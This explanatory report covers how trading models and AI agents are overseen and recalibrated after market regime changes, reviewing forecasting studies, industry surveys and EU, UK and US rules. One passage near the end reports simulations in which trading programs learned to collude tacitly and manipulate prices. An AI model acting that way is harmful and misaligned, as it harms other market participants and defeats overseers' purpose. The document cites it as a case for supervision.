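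Analysts did best on small companies whose shares trade rarely, and on companies that had many intangible assets such as research and know-how, were in fast-changing industries, or were at risk of financial distress. The AI did best where companies published a lot of information. Maryland Smith Research offers the pandemic and the financial crisis as examples of distress, but the data end in 2018, before the pandemic, and the draft measures distress by how much debt a company has. Analysts therefore understood indebted companies relatively well, but this doesn't show that they coped better when the whole market changed.

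The researchers then gave the analysts' forecasts to the AI as extra inputs. The combined model beat the AI alone in 54.8% of cases, according to Alpha Architect's summary of the paper. In the draft, it did better in 16 of 18 years and was almost level in the other two.

Combining analysts and AI also reduced extreme errors, which the draft defines as larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company in the previous three years. The published version reports that the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The draft's figures were lower, at 76% and 32%, but it gives enough detail to work out the overall effect. Analysts made extreme errors in 10.8% of forecasts and the AI in 12.4%, while the combined model still made them in about 9.9%.

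The improvement is smaller than the headline suggests because the AI alone would have avoided most of the analysts' extreme errors. For a fund that already has a model, the relevant comparison is with the model alone. In the draft, combining analysts with the AI produced about a fifth fewer extreme errors than the AI alone.

In this study, the software weighted analysts' views based on past results, and the analysts couldn't veto a forecast. This may be a better use of human judgement than an override, because the model can learn to ignore views that don't help. But it requires a long record of each kind of judgement, and a fund has few past regime breaks from which to learn how far to trust its managers in the next one.

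### When people overrule a model

Psychologists have found that people can rely on automatic advice too much or too little. Algorithm aversion, an error of the second kind, is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated it in 2015 with forecasting tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen a statistical model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters.

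Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. In a 1999 flight simulation study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with an unreliable automatic aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people without one did.

Algorithm aversion could hurt a trading fund by leading its manager to abandon a working model after an ordinary run of losses. Automation bias could lead the same manager to trust a broken model because its dashboard still looks normal. These errors don't cancel out, because they are likely to happen at different times. A manager may ignore a model's growing risk for months while it makes money, then stop trusting it after a crash.

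Algorithm aversion may be weaker in investing than in other fields. Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle ran an experiment in which young adults tied their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants showed no sign of algorithm aversion and cared mainly about returns, but they could not separate skill from luck when choosing between the two. This is probably a bigger problem for a fund than algorithm aversion, because a manager with no prejudice against models could still drop a good one after a bad quarter.

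The evidence on whether overrides improve forecasts is mixed, and much of it comes from outside finance. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Staff had adjusted many of the statistical forecasts by hand, and at three of the companies the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, probably because staff made them for a definite reason, such as a planned promotion. Upward adjustments were less useful than downward ones, which suggests wishful thinking.

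The closest experiment in finance concerns lending. In 2020 Anna Costello and colleagues reported a field experiment in which randomly chosen lenders could use a slider to adjust an AI model's credit assessments. These lenders made better lending decisions than those who could not adjust the assessments. But a lender may know things about a borrower that no database contains, and a trader watching a public share price seldom has that advantage.

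These findings support overrides based on a specific fact the model lacks, but give little support to frequent small corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. A fund that lets managers change positions by at most 10%, for example, might therefore lose little from bad overrides and still discourage anyone from switching the model off.

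### Leaving and returning

A manager who takes a fund out of a model's positions has to be right twice, once about when to leave and once about when to return. Suppose the positions start at 100 and the manager sells everything after a 10% loss, leaving 90 in cash. Without the override, the positions would have fallen to 80 and then climbed to 104. If we ignore interest and trading costs,

value with the override / value without it = exit level / re-entry level

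so the override pays only if the manager buys back below 90.

| Level at which the manager buys back | Final value of the fund |
|---|---|
| 84 | 111.4 |
| 90 | 104.0 |
| 96 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 93.6 |
| Never | 90.0 |

In every row, prices fell another 11% after the manager sold, so in that sense selling was right. But a manager who waits for reassurance and buys back at 96 still ends up 6.5 points behind the untouched model. Buying back at 84 means trusting a 5% rise from the low soon after the worst losses, and many rises of that size in a falling market don't last.

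If a manager has a 60% chance of getting each of the two decisions right, and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting both right is only 36%. Each decision would need a 71% chance of being right for the override to have even odds of beating the model.

A 10% drawdown is also a poor reason to leave a strategy. For the strategy in the CUSUM example, whose Sharpe ratio flips from 1 to −1, bad luck alone produces a drawdown that large about once every 159 trading days. If such a strategy breaks once every five years on average, and the manager treats each 10% drawdown as an alarm and then restarts the measurement, there will be about eight false alarms for every real one. The chance that the strategy has broken when an alarm sounds is therefore only about 11%.

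Each day out of the strategy saves 0.063% on average if it has broken and costs the same amount if it is healthy, so leaving pays on average only if the chance of a break is above 50%. Outside information can raise that chance. An announcement that is ten times as likely if the strategy has broken as if it is healthy would raise it from 11% to 56%, just enough to justify leaving. One that is only twice as likely would raise it to 20%. A fund that can't survive a larger loss may still have to sell at 11%, but it would give up about 4% for every three months out of a healthy strategy.

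Selling may also be difficult by the time a manager is sure. UBP's *Hedge fund quarterly review April 2026* (2026) describes this happening to discretionary macro funds, in which people bet on economic trends, in March 2026. Their managers trimmed risk at first, but when they wanted to get out as the sell-off continued, liquidity was falling and their positions increasingly moved together. UBP blames slower risk controls and the managers' belief in the reasons behind their trades. A fast rule isn't always better, though. Hedgeweek's *Macro hedge funds outpace trend followers amid market volatility* (2025) reports that systematic funds had lost over 11% by the end of May 2025 and that discretionary macro funds were ahead of them.

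Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* reports that equity hedge funds cut risk in the first week of November 2026 at the fastest pace in more than a decade. Prices kept falling for about two weeks, so the sales looked good at first. But as a group the funds still had little exposure when prices started rising again.

Rules can also re-enter the market late, as Wang's language-model agents did after the 2020 crash, but a fund can set the conditions for re-entry in advance. Hedgeweek notes that volatility-control funds buy again as price swings subside, whether or not anyone feels confident. A fund could similarly give each human override an expiry date, for example 20 trading days, after which the model's positions are restored unless somebody argues for an extension. The manager would still have to choose the date, but would do so before the fear of another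 loss sets in. Cutting positions by half instead of selling everything would halve both the cost of a wrong exit and the benefit of a right one.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of the studies described here ran the same adaptive trading system through a regime change with and without human recalibration. Costello and colleagues had the right kind of control group, but they studied lending rather than a market break. Cao and colleagues compared a model with and without human input, but nobody retuned the model.

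Funds could produce some of this evidence themselves by running an untouched copy of the model on paper after every override and logging the reason for the override and when they plan to end it. The copy's results would look somewhat better than real trading, because paper trades don't move prices, and that matters a lot in a crowded sell-off. A fairer test would split the real portfolio into two equal halves and apply each override to one of them, chosen at random. Each override would then have half its usual effect on the fund's returns, whether it helped or hurt.

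Testing whether human overrides beat the model would take data from many funds. If overrides truly beat the model 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 independent overrides for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a coin toss. A fund that overrides its model twice a year would take a century to produce that many. A hundred such funds could produce them in a year, but if most came in the same bad month, they would amount to little more than a single test of how overrides perform during one regime change.

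## What firms report and what regulators require

Funds have not pooled their records of human overrides, so most evidence about how trading firms divide work between people and models comes from the firms' conference talks and their answers to regulators' surveys. Rules that reserve some decisions for people affect what firms report, because a firm that must name someone to approve its models will report that people approve them.

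### Surveys

In August 2020, five months after the pandemic crash, the Bank of England asked banks how Covid had affected their machine learning. Around 35% said their models had performed worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, 2020). That is about nine of the 26 banks surveyed, but the 26 together held around 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*).

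Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was sudden movement in variables such as unemployment and mortgage relief, after which banks had to recalibrate both machine-learning and traditional models. This is good evidence that a break can damage models in everyday use, but weaker evidence about trading, because banks at the time used machine learning mostly to deal with customers and manage risk. The figures also don't show how much accuracy the models lost, or whether people or programs recalibrated them.

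The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 2% of AI applications made fully autonomous decisions. Another 2% combined automation with "dynamic models", which presumably are models that update themselves in use.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK markets, published a new edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It included questions about AI agents, and 105 firms answered the detailed questions. The table gives the results from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

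| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone on some things, with human approval for others | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The 2026 figure of 2% represents about two of the 105 firms. At most 9% of firms expected to use agents for tasks like executing trades or making payments within a year. The 2024 figure was also 2%, but it counted applications rather than firms, so the two figures don't show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

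Neither survey measures how often trading models need human recalibration. Both define autonomy by how much people are involved in placing orders, regardless of whether the system can update itself. A frozen model would therefore count as autonomous if it sent orders all day without human involvement.

Differing definitions of autonomy also explain why surveys disagree so widely. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with the Bank's 2%. If "autonomy" includes acting within predefined rules, the Bank's figure would be at least 46%, which would close most of the gap.

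The 2026 survey reported a low level of autonomy, but its findings on oversight are less reassuring. Although 94% of firms had a company-wide AI policy, DIGIT reports that only about half monitored their systems continuously and about half reviewed them periodically. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. The person formally in charge of such a system may therefore be unable to recalibrate it.

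### What practitioners say

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026. This appears to conflict with Bridgewater's description of a fund of nearly $2bn that it launched in 2024, which it said used machine learning as the main basis for its decisions. The two accounts can both be true if people still approve what the models recommend, or if "AI" in the newer report means language-model agents.

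Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports how executives from the three firms described their use of AI at a New York conference in October 2026. Some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research. But the firm encourages its fundamental investors to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, rather than have it form investment views on its own. A Bridgewater partner said that keeping autonomous agents from creating security or operational risks was still an unsolved problem.

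Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to rely too heavily on AI output. This resembles automation bias, and if Bond is right, keeping people in charge of a model isn't enough to protect a fund. Man Group has nevertheless been automating research. Its Man Numeric unit said in 2025 that a system called AlphaGPT proposes and tests trading signals, which a human committee reviews before they go live. Staff there still authorise changes, but the system now does much of the work of finding them.

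In an interview with Lyudvig (2026) for *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Alex Voitenok, deputy investment chief at the quantitative manager Acadian, describes automated trading as working alongside human oversight.

CFA Institute's *Keynesian Folly* (2026), an opinion piece on the institute's blog, argues that markets will always need human oversight. Its main argument is that a profitable pattern attracts money, which destroys the pattern, so any model eventually stops working because of its own success. The piece adds that models can only reflect the past, so a person has to recognise when the rules have changed.

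The three steps are sound, but they show only that a person or a system must keep revising the models. People also learn from the past, and their trades also destroy the patterns they find. The piece supports its claim by analogy with Kurt Gödel's proof that certain formal systems can't be both complete and consistent. Markets aren't formal systems, and human analysts would not obviously be exempt from a limit of that kind. The piece doesn't compare systems with and without human supervision.

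The opposite view also has experienced supporters. *Quants warn over flaws in machine learning predictions* describes an older debate in London, where Nicholas Harper, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, compared a trading model to a program trained on a million pictures of dogs. Harper said most of that training would be useless if all the dogs then lost their hair. Nick Granger, then investment chief of Man Group's AHL unit, replied that older kinds of quantitative model would fail too, and that machine learning had one advantage because "the algorithms can learn."

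Granger was right that a market break hurts every kind of model. But a program needs examples of the new conditions to learn from, and these arrive slowly after a break. In the same debate, David Jessop of UBS added that a computer can play the board game Go against itself any number of times, but has only one market history to learn from.

A few firms have marketed funds as fully autonomous. In January 2016 the Hong Kong company Aidyia launched a fund that made all its share trades without human intervention, and its co-founder Ben Goertzel told Wired, "If we all die, it would keep trading." Sentient Technologies in San Francisco ran a fund whose program created trading strategies by combining and mutating the most successful ones. Staff reportedly intervened only to adjust settings such as the level of risk. The fund made about 4% in 2017 and closed in 2018, less than two years after it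 opened.

Sentient's closure is weak evidence against autonomy, because many small funds run by people also close within a few years. Its design is more informative than its returns, because Sentient left the risk settings to people even though it had every reason to advertise complete autonomy. Choosing those settings is one of the four tasks that "recalibration" covers.

All these speakers had a commercial interest in what they said. Firms that charge for human judgement benefit if clients believe that machines can't replace it, and the CFA Institute earns its income by certifying human analysts. Aidyia and Sentient needed to stand out from thousands of other funds. Man Group sells both systematic and discretionary funds, so its two executives had less reason to favour one side, although neither would have wanted to alarm clients.

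Firms' spending is better evidence than their statements of whether trading models still need human oversight. Most large funds still employ people to watch their models, though a large fund could save millions by dismissing them. However, regulation requires many firms to employ such people whether or not they improve returns, and investors and lenders often want them too.

### Rules for trading algorithms

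The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which the UK kept when it left the EU. Its first article, *General organisational requirements*, makes firms set out who is responsible for approving a trading algorithm and its later updates. Other articles follow the algorithm through its working life:

1. Before the algorithm trades, the firm tests it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, and that it keeps working under stress. A person chosen by senior management then authorises it. The firm also sets limits on its positions and on the number, price and value of its orders.
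2. While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. A kill switch must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system disables it until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
3. Every year, the firm validates its algorithms and controls. The risk team writes a report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it.
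4. Before any "substantial update", the firm tests the algorithm again, and the designated person has to authorise the new version.

None of these steps checks whether the strategy still makes money. Real-time monitoring is meant to catch disorderly trading, such as a flood of mistaken orders, which can show up in seconds. The flip in Sharpe ratio from 1 to −1 took an average of 212 trading days to detect, and a firm could comply fully with RTS 6 that whole time. The yearly stress test includes running the system at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months, which would reveal an overloaded computer but not a model that assumes stocks and bonds move in opposite directions.

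RTS 6 requires authorisation only for algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, so a model that merely advises a human trader does not need it. The regulation covers investment firms such as banks, brokers and market makers, but often not hedge funds that trade through a broker.

In August 2025 the FCA published a review of how well ten firms that trade with their own money were following these rules. Their governance had improved since a similar review in 2018, but the FCA still found material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse (Global Trading, *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*). Firms' yearly self-assessments also varied widely in detail (Hogan Lovells, *FCA publishes observations following a multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*). In two cases the FCA asked for an attestation, a formal statement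 used to make sure a firm fixes its problems (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

#### The US market access rule

The main US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve a strategy or a retrained model.

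The SEC's first penalty under its market access rule was a $12m fine against the broker Knight Capital, which lost over $460m in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and orders reaching the eighth activated old code that kept buying and selling. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

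Knight's staff also made the problem worse while trying to stop it, by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too. A limit that blocked orders automatically would have saved far more money than their intervention did. The market regime had not changed, but the case shows that a rushed human correction can do serious damage.

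#### Guidance for US banks

For fifteen years, the standard US text on model risk was a letter known as SR 11-7, issued in 2011. It expected banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes. US bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is one of those regulators.)

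The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is more flexible. It sets no yearly review and bases the timing of validation on several factors, including how often and how much a model changes. When performance departs meaningfully from expectations, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. After a regime break, for example, a bank might trade small positions with a hastily refitted model while checking it.

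The guidance isn't enforceable, and it mainly concerns banks with more than $30bn in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover the systems that modify themselves most freely. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for generative and agentic AI, and in April the regulators were planning to ask for information on how banks use it.

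The table compares how the three sets of rules treat the four tasks of recalibration.

| Task | RTS 6 | Rule 15c3-5 | US bank guidance (not binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change | Real-time monitoring for disorderly trading | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Monitoring of performance as markets change |
| Deciding what to relearn | Left to the firm | Left to the firm | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping |
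| Limiting losses | Position and order limits, kill switch | Credit, capital and order limits | Possible limits on models not yet validated |
| Authorising the new model | A designated person approves substantial updates | No approval of individual models | Validation, with timing that depends on the changes |

The binding rules are strictest about limits and barely cover what a model should learn from a new market regime. Deciding this may be the hardest of the four tasks.

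### When a nightly refit becomes a new model

Suppose a model is trained on the latest three years of prices, or 756 trading days, and is refitted every night. Each refit adds one day and drops the oldest, which replaces about 0.13% of the data. Few people would call any one of these refits a substantial update. After a year, a third of the data is new, and after three years the model has in effect been replaced, because none of the data behind the approved version remains.

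RTS 6 requires authorisation for a "substantial update", and a review and a record for a "material change". Its articles on testing and approval don't define either term. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires staff to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing an algorithmic strategy or making a "significant modification" to one. Under its 2016 guidance, this generally means a change to the code that affects the strategy's logic. Switching data suppliers usually doesn't count, but changing a strategy's benchmark index does.

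A nightly refit isn't significant by that test, because the code stays the same. But a refit can reverse a strategy. If the coefficient on last year's return changes from positive to negative, a program that bought rising shares will start selling them.

Having a person approve every refit, at 15 minutes each and 252 refits a year, would take 63 hours a year for one model. A firm with 200 models would need about seven full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reviewing changes that were just noise. They would probably end up approving everything, which is the cognitive surrender that Bond warned about.

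It makes more sense to approve the refitting procedure. Somebody tests and authorises the training code, the length of the data window, the inputs, the objective and the limits, and each nightly refit then follows the approved procedure. Shortening the window from three years to three months after a crash would need new approval, because it changes the procedure. Capponi and colleagues' program, which chooses its own window, could also run under this kind of approval if it covered the list of windows and the method for choosing among them.

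The EU's AI Act of 2024 shows that a regulator can approve a range of future changes to a system in advance. When a high-risk system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as a substantial modification. Trading algorithms aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act doesn't settle what RTS 6 means.

The weakness of this approach is that people test the procedure on old regimes. After a break, an approved procedure can produce a model that nobody expected. A firm can guard against this by measuring how far the live model has moved from the last version that a person approved. If both versions have volatility σ and their returns have a correlation of ρ, the volatility of the difference between their returns is

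σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Take a volatility of 10% and suppose each night's version has a correlation of 0.999 with the previous one. If the nightly changes are unrelated to each other, the correlations multiply, and the model moves away from the approved version like this:

| Nights since approval | Correlation with the approved version | Volatility of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.980 | 2.0% |
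| 63 | 0.939 | 3.5% |
| 252 | 0.777 | 6.7% |

A rule that triggers a human review when a version differs from the previous night's by more than 1% would never take effect. A rule that compares each version with the approved one, with a 2% threshold, would trigger a review about once a month. If a break lowered the nightly correlation to 0.99, the second rule would trigger a review after about two nights.

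People would then spend their time on the refits that matter most. The old model would keep trading during a review, so the threshold should come with a default, such as trading at half size until somebody decides.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions are harder to fit into the rules. The agent that Kim and colleagues tested would arguably have needed authorisation every five days, each time for a substantial update. A firm could approve the rewriting procedure in advance, but the resulting instructions are free text, which has no obvious range to test. It is much easier to set limits on a short list of rules, like the one Chen and colleagues used. The firm could, for example, authorise any discount between 10% and 50% on optimistic forecasts and require approval for anything else.

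RTS 6 also requires a record of who made each material change to the software and who approved it. The drafters assumed both would be people. If a language model made the change, the firm would presumably have to name whoever is responsible for the model. The altered parameters at Two Sigma show why such records matter even when people make all the changes.

A supplier can also change a trading system without the firm doing anything. If a fund's agent uses an outside company's language model and that company replaces it, the same instructions may lead to different trades. RTS 6 makes the firm fully responsible for software it buys in, so it would be wise for the firm to stay on a set version and test any replacement as it would its own updates. Few firms understand their suppliers' systems, so supplier changes may be a bigger gap in practice than nightly refits.

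International guidance supports continued checking but does not specify when humans must recalibrate a system. In 2021 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) advised regulators to require firms to test AI in both calm and stressed conditions before deployment and to validate its results continuously afterwards. The UK's FCA added to its guidance in 2026, publishing examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* in October and its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November.

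### Legal duties and trading results

Regulators require supervision mainly to keep markets orderly and to make somebody accountable, and neither aim depends on people being good at recalibrating models. RTS 6 is meant to prevent a strategy from disrupting an exchange, even if the strategy is profitable, but not from losing 30% through a long series of normal orders. A person could satisfy the law by testing, approving and monitoring as it prescribes without ever improving a trade.

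Models would still need some supervision even if they adapted perfectly, because a model that learns from profits can learn something illegal. 凤凰网 reports that in simulations by researchers at the Wharton School, trading programs that never communicated gradually learned to respond to each other in ways that amounted to manipulating prices. A nightly refit that raised returns this way would pass any test based on profit, so someone has to check how the model makes its money.

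The FCA's review of ten firms doesn't show whether supervision improves results either, because it checked whether firms followed the rules and didn't compare their losses. Researchers could learn more by comparing firms that came under RTS 6 when it took effect in January 2018 with similar firms that didn't, counting trading halts, mistaken orders and losses in volatile weeks before and after that date. Firms that expected the rules may have improved their controls early, which would make the effect look smaller. The study would also measure the combined effect of tests, limits and human approval, so any improvement could come from the automatic limits alone.

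Rules for individual firms also do little about crowding, because every firm can comply while all their models sell the same shares. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee looked at what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

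The Bank had already told Parliament in April that it was running simulations and working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Simulations could also test human supervision, by checking whether fifty risk managers who see the same alarm would hold their positions or all use the kill switch. Kill switches cancel offers to buy as well as offers to sell, so if every firm used one at once, the remaining sellers would lose their buyers.
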